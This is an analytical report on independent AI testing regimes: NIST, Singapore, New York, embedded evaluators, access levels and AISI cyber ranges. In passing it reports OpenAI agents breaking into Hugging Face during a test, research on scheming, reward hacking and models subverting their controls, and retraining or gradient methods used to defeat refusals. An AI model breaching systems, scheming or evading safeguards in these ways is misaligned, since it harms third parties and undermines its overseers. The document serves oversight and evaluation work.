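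In the third test, the model must determine whether three frames from a video show a public-safety emergency. NIST has 3,000 sets of frames, taken from videos of scripted scenes mostly filmed at a distance. Human annotators watched the videos to supply the answers. NIST's specification doesn't describe any check of whether the annotators agreed with each other.

The scoring here is more complicated, because missing an emergency and raising a false alarm are not equally serious. NIST (2026) assumes that emergencies make up 1% of cases and treats a false alarm as 20 times as serious as a miss. The score is therefore the share of emergencies missed plus 1,980 times the share of non-emergencies that trigger an alarm. Lower is better, and a system that never raised the alarm would score 1. These weights are surprising, because the same document stresses that slow responses lead to deaths, yet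 it treats a missed emergency as one-twentieth as serious as a dispatcher looking at three pictures unnecessarily.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one model, which it calls "Example Model 1". NIST says only that the model is open source and came out in the autumn of 2025.

| Test | Example Model 1 | 95% confidence interval | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 | At most 0.22 |
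| Genome variants | 0.56 | 0.55 to 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Public-safety events | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 1 |

The last column is calculated from the scoring formulas to make the results easier to interpret, and is not from NIST. On two of the three tests, the model did worse than a person would by answering without looking at the images. On the genome test, reversing every answer would have improved its score to 0.44, so it was probably misreading something consistently. The cause could be the images, the wording of the question or the model itself.

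The meaning of the public-safety score of 0.07 depends on the weights. With the weights as printed and 3,000 sets of frames, even one false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The model would therefore have raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies, which would be remarkable. But if NIST printed the two costs the wrong way round, the multiplier should be about 5 instead of 1,980, and the same score could include some false alarms.

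The example model's entry is dated 1 May 2026, about four weeks before the test specifications, so NIST probably tested the model to try out the procedure. In mid-August the results page listed no other model, and no later scores appear to be public, so the programme has not yet compared two models.

NIST warns that because AITE has few datasets and tasks, nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new ones. Some generalisation may become possible once there are many more. For instance, anyone who had seen only the example model's public-safety score would have expected it to do better on the other images. NIST also says that a result is not an endorsement by the agency or the government. That disclaimer may not stop a company from truthfully advertising its model as "tested by NIST".

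### Scale AI's agreement with the American institute

NIST's AI institute had tried having a private company build a test before NIST's testing division opened AITE. In February 2025 the institute, now CAISSI, announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds testing tools for government and business. Their first joint benchmark appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the benchmark and how the partners divided the work.

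The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions, which experts collected and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed. Older benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, such as for a nerve agent recipe, while DualChem uses realistic questions with more than one possible purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process can make a good material or a bad one.

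Scale put the questions to about 30 leading models. They answered around half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

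The last finding is worrying, because a company might assume that a model that recognises danger will also act on it. A high rate of answers is harder to judge, because chemists ask dual-use questions every day for good reasons. Scale also says it wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets, but only an uplift trial could measure that.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale built the test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the government must analyse the results and make the decisions. This split is sensible because the institute has a small budget and Scale employs professional test builders, but it also gives Scale an interest in the government wanting more tests. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could "easily" build similar tests in any field officials care about. The first took about 20 months from the announcement of the agreement, so others may be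 harder to produce than he suggests.

Fenkell also argues, as NIST does, for questions that are new to every model. Scale has withheld DualChem's data, but if it tested some of the 30 models through their developers' servers, the questions have already passed through those servers, though without the answers.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

In NIST's programme and in the Scale agreement, the testers write a task and see how models handle it. Singapore's programmes start with products that people already use. They come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation.

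They started with the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May they had paired 17 organisations that used generative AI, which produces text or images, with 16 specialist testers. TechNode Global reported that the organisations came from ten industries, including finance and healthcare. On 7 July 2025 the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Tests take place on the computers of the tester or the company that owns the application, because the sandbox, despite its name, provides no software environment for testing.

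The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* limits testing to applications and excludes the general-purpose models they are built on. A hospital's chatbot can give a wrong dose because someone loaded an old guideline into it, and testing the underlying model would not reveal that error. The application must also be in use or intended for use, and testing it must add to what the foundation already knows, so a company with a customer-service chatbot like those already tested may be turned down.

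A deployer, an organisation that uses an AI application, starts by applying to the foundation. The foundation assesses the application and introduces the deployer to possible testers, who must show that they can design tests and run them on a large scale. The two parties agree terms between themselves and have up to three months to finish. IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide, suggests what to look for:

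- invented or false statements, known as hallucinations;
- undesirable content;
- disclosure of private data;
- vulnerability to prompts that someone has written to make the application misbehave.

Participants may leave out parts of the guide, but the foundation asks them to explain why and uses their answers to improve the guidance.

IMDA and the foundation give advice and make introductions for free. Testers may charge the deployer, particularly if they have already done one free test in the programme. In July 2025 the organisers were working on a subsidy that would cover part of that fee if the testing was done in Singapore and other conditions were met.

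The detailed results stay with the deployer and the tester. Neither IMDA nor any other regulator sees them unless a participant asks for that. The public gets a case study that describes the application, the risks, the tests and the practical difficulties, but the rules do not require it to include the test results. Keeping the results private probably attracts companies that would never submit to a public leaderboard. It also means that a customer can read how a tester examined a chatbot and still not know how well the chatbot did.

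By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors in 12 countries and territories, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. The latest round had 13 pairs and the pilot had 17 deployers, so the figure of 30 probably includes the pilot, and the sandbox itself seems to have added 13 applications in about ten months. That is a modest number for a programme meant to help a testing industry grow, though each test takes a lot of work.

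The applications in the latest round show how much that work varies. Changi General Hospital and the tester Guardrails AI examined a chatbot that junior doctors use to look up diagnosis, treatment and doses. The Singapore Academy of Law had the firm Resaro test a tool that finds relevant cases and legislation. A Thai company's internal chatbot had to handle Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. The firm AIDX tested MangaChat, a chatbot that gives children and young people early emotional support. Checking MangaChat's replies against a list of forbidden words would catch some failures, but it would not show whether the chatbot had comforted an unhappy child or made things worse.

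Testers in the programme drew similar lessons. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS said that it was easy to run tests and compute numbers but hard to choose the tests and interpret the numbers. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI found that companies have to define good behaviour as carefully as bad behaviour. PwC's Matthew Dodgson noticed that businesses often judge outputs by subjective internal standards, such as whether a text suits their customers. The Singapore Economic Development Board reported that the pilot also showed human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to reading the results.

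These lessons are believable partly because they are inconvenient for the testers who learned them, since a testing firm would earn more from a fully automatic product that it could sell to everyone. But a firm that sells expert advice also has a reason to say that experts are indispensable. PRISM Eval, another of the testers, complained about the cost and complexity of testing and wanted smaller companies to have access to it, which will be difficult if every application needs its own experts.

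The sandbox gives no regulatory approval. A regulator that takes part mainly watches and learns, and the organisers do not expect it to give a company any assurance about its legal position. A participant can truthfully say that a specialist tested its product, but not that Singapore approved it.

### Accrediting testers in Singapore

A business that wants a test outside the sandbox has to find a tester itself, and it may not know how to recognise a good one. Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) is meant to address this problem. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it on 18 May 2026, and the foundation behind it calls it the first of its kind in Asia. The Singapore Economic Development Board says the programme is needed because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and few firms have the necessary skills.

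The programme is for firms that sell testing as a service. A company that only sells testing software does not qualify. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists what assessors will examine:

- **Technical competence:** whether the firm can really perform the tests it offers, measured against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit.
- **Good standing:** a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore.
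- **Finances:** whether the firm can stay in business.
- **Operations:** whether it has the staff and capacity for the work.
- **Business scope:** whether its description of its services matches what it can do.

Only the first criterion directly concerns the quality of the tests. The commitment to Singapore serves the country's economy, and the rest protect customers from a firm that collapses halfway through a job or promises too much. None of the criteria covers a firm's ties to its clients. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion, one of the interested firms, said that accreditation would let testers prove their independence as well as their competence, but the published criteria support only the claim about competence.

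Firms pay no fees. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which firms must reapply and meet any new standards the foundation has adopted. Accredited firms may also get introductions to customers, and they can help to develop the testing standards. The process is somewhat circular, because lessons from the pilot went into the Starter Kit, which assessors will use to judge firms. AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan have shown interest in accreditation, and all except PwC tested applications in the sandbox's latest round. These firms know more about testing than almost anyone else in Singapore, so the foundation could hardly write good standards without them. But it should also consult people who buy tests and people whom a bad chatbot might harm.

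The foundation states that accreditation shows a firm can test for certain stated risks, and that the firm's approval does not guarantee that an application is safe. The assessment covers the application only as it was at the time of the test. It leaves out risks that emerge later, differences between the test and real use, and problems that arise when the application connects to other companies' systems. The buyer remains responsible for deciding how much risk to accept.

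GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* describes the result as an accredited list of testing firms. The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. In July it was still discussing the scope with industry and inviting firms to express interest. It is unclear whether the programme opened on time.

### New York's testing centre

On 10 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched an AI testing programme that Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the first run by an American state. Hochul said the stakes were too high "to simply take AI companies at their word". The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will do the testing.

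The centre's researchers will choose which advanced AI systems to test, whereas NIST and the Singapore sandbox rely on participants to volunteer. They will study the systems' risks and pass the evidence to public officials. They will also look at responsible uses of AI in fields such as medicine and scientific discovery. More than 80 scientists from the state will contribute, but some may do so only part-time, so the figure may not be comparable with AISI's technical staff, which is of similar size.

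The centre's computing power comes from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private organisations. That sum covers the whole partnership, so it gives little idea of what the centre can spend on testing.

The centre's main weakness is its limited access to models. According to Engadget, it can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. Its researchers therefore cannot find a new model's dangers until the public is already able to use it. New York's RAISE Act will make large developers publish more about their safety work from January 2027, but it will not give the centre access to unreleased models.

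Researchers can still test a commercial product as ordinary customers, and they can run a model with public weights on Empire AI's machines. They may also be freer to publish than an institute with early access, since a company cannot punish them by withholding its next model. A state agency considering a chatbot for benefit claims would learn more from a careful test of the product on sale than from a secret report on an early version of the model. The centre launched too recently to have shown whether it can do such work well.

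### A joint test across languages

Some tests need more kinds of expertise than one country has. A model may reliably refuse harmful requests in English but not in Kiswahili, and a testing team in London may have nobody who could spot the failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes, ran a joint exercise on this problem. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, together with offices from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia also contributed. The United States is not on the department's list of participants.

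The exercise was a safeguard test of whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. The network also wanted to improve the testing method so that results from different countries would be more consistent.

Scores are hard to compare across languages because each one depends on a translator and a grader as well as on the model. Suppose a tester asks in English how to get into a locked car, and the model refuses. If the Korean translation sounds like a question from a driver who has lost the keys, the model may help, and the difference between the two scores will come from the translation. Graders can also differ. One may count a reply as safe because it begins with a warning, while another counts it as unsafe because the instructions follow. If the first grades French replies and the second grades Japanese ones, the model will look safer in French even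 when it behaves identically in both languages. Teams can reduce the problem by writing a common grading guide with worked examples, and by having two people grade some of the same replies to see how often they agree.

As well as government staff, Australia used researchers from five organisations: Data61 (part of the national science agency, CSIRO), the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence, Mileva Security Labs and the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales. A country without a large institute can take part this way if it can find enough outside specialists and someone in government who understands their results.

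## What makes a tester independent

A government that hires outside specialists, as Australia did for the joint test, has to judge how free they are to report what they find. Some testers described as "independent" take no money from the company they examine, while at least one runs a joint business with it.

### Kinds of tester

Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and its American counterpart can draw on classified information and the government scientists who know it. Private testers need the government's help to get access to either.

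The best-known private evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Such groups are mostly non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what models can do without human help and reviews companies' own risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer. These groups can spend months on questions that no customer would pay them to answer, but they need outside funding to do so. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, about seven times CAISI's annual budget.

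Commercial firms such as Irregular, which tests how well models can attack computer systems, can serve many clients and hire more staff as demand grows. But the client is often the model's developer, so the firm may be able to publish only what its contract allows. University researchers are better placed to invent methods, explain them in full and train future testers, but they seldom have early access to a model or enough computing power to test one at length.

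Outside researchers who have no agreement with an AI company test its products as ordinary customers. The company doesn't set their questions or read their drafts, so they can examine things a commissioned tester hasn't been asked to examine. But they can't see unreleased models, and the company can close their accounts.

### Six questions about independence

A tester's independence depends on the answers to six questions:

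1. Who chooses the tester?
2. Who pays?
3. What access does the tester get?
4. How much time does it have?
5. Who controls publication?
6. What protects the tester from retaliation or legal threats?

Transluce's evaluation at OpenAI is a good example because its published terms are unusually detailed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, of 13 November 2026, describes a six-week project in OpenAI's offices. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether its models behave as their developers intend. It wants to know how well they catch deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task.

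OpenAI agreed to work with Transluce, but each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for security or confidentiality problems and for conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to screen outsiders before showing them trade secrets, but it could also use this power to keep out someone known for harsh reports.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment, so they have no fee to lose. However, OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks, and a company that supplies the computers can still limit a test by limiting their use.

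The evaluators get a "handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents that argue for the models' safety. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

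The six weeks of work run from early December to about mid-January, including Christmas and New Year. That may be long enough to review a selection of tests, but it leaves little time to build new ones, run them and follow up unexpected results.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results, however serious, about internal-only models, although the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version.

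Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the same committee. OpenAI does not promise in the published terms that it won't end the relationship or take legal action over an unwelcome finding. The two organisations plan to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so OpenAI could respond to a damaging report by dropping the plan. Transluce is well protected against financial pressure but much less protected against losing access.

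### Retaliation and legal threats

The last of the six questions also concerns the people who talk to testers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack. In October, OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety.

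OpenAI said that the dismissed employees had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid their employer would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. If employees avoid evaluators, the evaluators will find it harder to learn where to look.

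Researchers without an agreement face a different danger. To find a weakness in a safeguard, they often have to try to break it, which a company's terms of use may forbid. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for a "safe harbour".

A safe harbour would require a company to promise, at least, not to sue researchers who act in good faith and not to close their accounts. Either promise alone is of limited use, because researchers can't finish their work without an account and may stop if they receive a lawyer's letter.

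It is hard to decide who acted in good faith. A criminal looking for a jailbreak can claim to be a researcher, so a company cannot ignore every attack on its filters. But if the company makes the decision itself, researchers who have embarrassed it get the least protection. An outside body could register researchers and settle disputes, as long as it didn't demand so much paperwork that only large institutions could apply.

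### Levels of access

In 2023 outsiders could verify very little. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) found that none of ten major developers provided third-party assessments of how well their risk mitigations worked. A year later, voluntary outside audits of the leading private models still relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) compared this to judging software without reading or modifying its source code.

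They gave several reasons why such access is not enough. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they may miss a failure that only an odd string of characters triggers. Testers also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, they may not be able to tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the filter would not come with it.

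**White-box** access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights and the signals that pass through it. **Grey-box** access lets the auditor examine only some of this. Casper and colleagues also introduced the term **outside-the-box** access for access to information about how the company built and uses the model. The following table divides access into finer levels.

| Access | What the tester gets | A question it helps to answer |
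|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The answers that a customer would get | Does the product give wrong or harmful answers to requests like these? |
| A version without safeguards | Answers with filters and refusals reduced or removed | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Visible reasoning | The text a model produces on the way to its answer | Did the model misunderstand the task, or plan to break the rules? |
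| Permission to retrain | The ability to train the model further on the tester's examples | Does it have abilities that ordinary prompts fail to bring out? |
| Internal weights | The model's numbers and internal signals | Which parts of the network produce a behaviour, and which unlikely inputs would trigger it? |
| Company records | Training data, code, internal results, logs and interviews with staff | Did the company do what it claims, and does its monitoring cover every use? |

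A tester does not have to get these kinds of access in order. A tester who can read company records may never see the model's weights, and a company can let a tester retrain a model through a controlled connection without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" if the tester can run any process on the model but can't copy it.

Access to the weights makes attacks more efficient because the tester can calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer. A program can then make thousands of small improvements to the prompt, while a person limited to queries would have to guess. Retraining lets the tester get past a model's refusals to find out how much it knows. For example, if a developer has taught a model to refuse questions about growing viruses, the tester can train it on examples of helpful answers until it stops refusing.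 Anyone can do the same to a model with public weights, so a test without retraining may underestimate how much such a model can help an attacker.

The group that later became METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the group could not have reliably judged the model's risky capabilities without testing the final version and doing its own retraining.

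*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, and that queries have advantages of their own: they show how the system actually behaves, work on models with very different internal structures, and require the developer to reveal less. For a hospital worried about wrong doses, asking the finished chatbot a few hundred well-chosen questions would be more useful than having a map of its network. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because both hold that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is supposed to establish.

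Since 2024, the most important additions to testers' access have been models' visible reasoning and company records. A tester who reads a model's reasoning may discover that the model gave the right answer for a bad reason, though the text may not fully show how the model reached that answer. Records let a tester check the company as well as the model. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR some unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. A company still decides which documents to hand over, so a good reviewer has to ask for ones the company hasn't offered.

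### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and sees some of what its employees see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release comes too late, because the company may already have used the model internally for months. According to Apollo, the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it.

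Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. For instance, if a developer claimed that it monitored every agent, an evaluator could list the places where agents run and look for any without monitoring. This method makes vague assurances harder to defend. But an evaluator who checks only the developer's claims may miss a danger that those claims don't cover.

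In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to do the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems. The companies have since done so in different ways.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a large consultancy, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard. Under Anthropic's own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. But a consultancy that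 sells a developer's products also benefits when the developer does well, even if it holds no equity.

The same announcement, of 15 October, has more encouraging news about METR. Anthropic had started to give METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological threats.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but argued that METR's team of six cannot audit a leading AI company. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him warning that they would spend most of their capacity "just keeping up" with the documents. That is a good reason not to treat their report as a verdict on the whole company, but a small team can still investigate one question properly if it is free to choose the question.

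On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Transluce, they are:

- Apollo Research, which will look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them;
- METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, a form of training in which rewards shape what a model does;
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training.

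Goodfire's work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it is a weak check on OpenAI. METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities within the training run the agreement covers.

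Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

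An employee with information that could embarrass their employer has to go through that employer to reach Apollo. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

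The arrangement gives evaluators far more than query access, and OpenAI was not legally required to offer it. It is still less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Employees don't see everything either, but they overhear things that nobody chose to share with them.

### The November 2026 study

An evaluator can design good tests and still depend on someone else to run them. Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control. **Design authority** means deciding which harms to test for, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. **Infrastructure authority** means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests depend on.

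The study searched for AI evaluation projects concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025, found more than 200 candidates, selected 47 for closer assessment and kept 12. Three researchers, working separately, classified every project using published documents, then resolved disagreements by discussion. The study also coded the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint exercises run by the international network of government institutes.

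| | Controls the infrastructure | Relies on others' infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs the tests** | Constrained independence: three African projects | Dependent innovation: five African projects |
| **Contributes to others' design** | Execution without design: found only in the joint exercises | Extractive collaboration: four African projects |

Only two projects, Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, reached the highest level of independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan speech-recognition project, had a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti, a South African project, used university hardware and some rented computing. Projects that had only design authority were rated "partial" at most. For example, an African research community designed the Uhura benchmark, but its creators tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on it using free credits from OpenAI, which was therefore helping to fund a test of its own models.

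More computers would not always help. A fetal ultrasound study used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, but researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis.

In the joint exercises, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but the reports do not record it running a model in any of them. They do not record Canada's institute running one either, so the pattern isn't simply one of rich and poor countries. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's institute, which was best able to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring.

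The study has clear limits. It acknowledges that the link between independence and infrastructure is partly true by definition, because its definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Twelve projects are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and an institute may have run models without recording it. Canada may also have preferred its role. The study counts a grant as the evaluator's own resource, although a foundation can decline to renew one.

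The distinction is also useful outside Africa. Transluce will choose its methods and write its own report, but OpenAI owns the models, pays for the computing and decides on further access. Under Adan and colleagues' classification, this arrangement is close to dependent innovation.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

One way to reduce this dependence is to stop companies from picking their own examiners. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body with four main features:

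- direct government oversight of the firms that audit AI;
- formal accreditation, with minimum standards for auditors;
- lasting funding for auditors, from fees that companies opt into;
- neutral assignment of auditors to audits.

The plan's accreditation resembles Singapore's programme, but the neutral assignment of auditors is new and is the best part of the plan. The federation compares AI testing with financial auditing, where an independent board accredits auditors under government oversight, but American public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Under the clearinghouse, an auditor that annoyed one company could still get work from others, so it would have less reason to please its client.

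The voluntary fees are less convincing, because a company that expects a bad result can decline to pay, and one that pays can threaten to leave. The scheme would work better if participants gained something valuable, such as access to government contracts, or if Congress made the fee compulsory. Either change would meet more resistance from industry than a voluntary scheme.

Assignment also doesn't prevent every form of capture. Existing firms would know the most about setting accreditation standards, and might write ones that only they could meet. Political capture is also a danger. The federation expects federal agencies to become less independent after recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerns the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. It therefore proposes that Congress let agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing all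 the testing themselves. That would give politicians less direct influence over the results, but an administration that controlled the clearinghouse could still influence who gets accredited.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes placing funding for assessments with an independent non-profit advised by industry and civil society. This would keep the money further from the government and ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling it. The fund would set eligibility rules for assessors, including a record of testing safeguards and strong internal security. However, a private fund cannot force a company to let an assessor in.

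Security is a serious objection to both plans, because every additional tester is another target for thieves. METR reported two incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key for using public models and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The risk depends on what leaves the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues recommend controlled connections, secure rooms and legal duties, so that a tester can study a model without holding a copy. A clearinghouse could also vet testers once on behalf of all companies, which would leave each company with one less excuse for rejecting them.

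The clearinghouse could not quickly create more testers. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and assigning testers neutrally makes little difference if only one group can do a particular job. An expert on viruses can't fill in for an expert on model training. The clearinghouse would also have to hire skilled people from the same small pool to judge applicants. It would therefore make sense to start with a few kinds of audit for which several competent teams already exist, and to spend part of the money on training new testers.

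### Whether a state tester is neutral

Government institutes avoid some of these problems because taxpayers fund them and they don't depend on clients. But governments also want their own industries to succeed. The American institute has a mandate to secure US dominance of international standards, and Britain's AISI is part of a department that wants AI companies to invest in the country.

Another proposal would tie testing even more closely to promotion. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a laboratory that would identify AI security risks and also supply expertise for export promotion and trade negotiations. It would be a type of federally funded centre that the federation describes as independent and objective in its analysis. Such a centre could measure a model honestly, but its sponsor would still be the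 Commerce Department, which promotes exports.

An institute could show bias without falsifying any scores, through its choice of which models to test, which weaknesses to look for and which reports to publish. Even if all of CAISI's recent reports on Chinese models are accurate, someone who reads only those reports will learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than about the faults of American models.

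The bias also depends on which models are being compared. An American tester has no obvious national reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, so a domestic buyer choosing between those two can worry less about bias than a foreign government choosing between an American model and a Chinese one. The foreign government would do better with a second result from an institute in another country that used the same tasks and settings. AISI can sometimes provide one, but it relies on American companies for access. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing power to run such a test itself.

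## What a test result can establish, and how precisely

A tester with full access and freedom to publish can still misread its results. A result's meaning depends on the task, the conditions and the number of attempts. AISI's cyber tests are good examples because AISI publishes most of these details.

### From a question to a finding

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI tested it that month on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI later used to test Kimi K3. The testers had to make choices at every stage of the test.

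The claim that AI might help hackers is too vague to test, so AISI asked whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a company's network by itself. Its older tests could not answer that, because most were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge covers only a few skills, while a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that such challenges lack realism and represent defenders' monitoring poorly, which is why AISI started to build its own simulated networks, known as cyber ranges.

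Next, the testers built a task to represent the risk. They divided the attack into 32 steps, which let them record how far a model got when it didn't finish.

AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The token limit was the same as in the later test of Kimi K3, and neither test had defenders. The limit affected the result, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached it. A tester who set a lower limit would probably have reported a weaker model.

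AISI ran ten attempts. Repetition is necessary because a language model's output is partly random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

Scoring was fairly simple, since a model either controls the network at the end or doesn't. Mythos Preview was the first model to take control, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The average doesn't show how often a model completes the attack, because a model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average as Mythos Preview without ever taking over a network.

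AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it has access to the network. Each qualification comes from a choice the testers made earlier. Shortening this to "Mythos Preview can hack companies" leaves out that the network was small, that it had no defenders, and that the model was given access to it.

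### Why a success sets a lower bound

A successful attempt proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, even if it fails in seven attempts out of ten. The result is therefore a **lower bound** on its ability, and the model may be able to do more. A failure proves much less, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or a larger budget.

This argument assumes that the model succeeded by using the ability being tested. If it found the password in a file the testers left behind by mistake, its success does not show that it has that ability.

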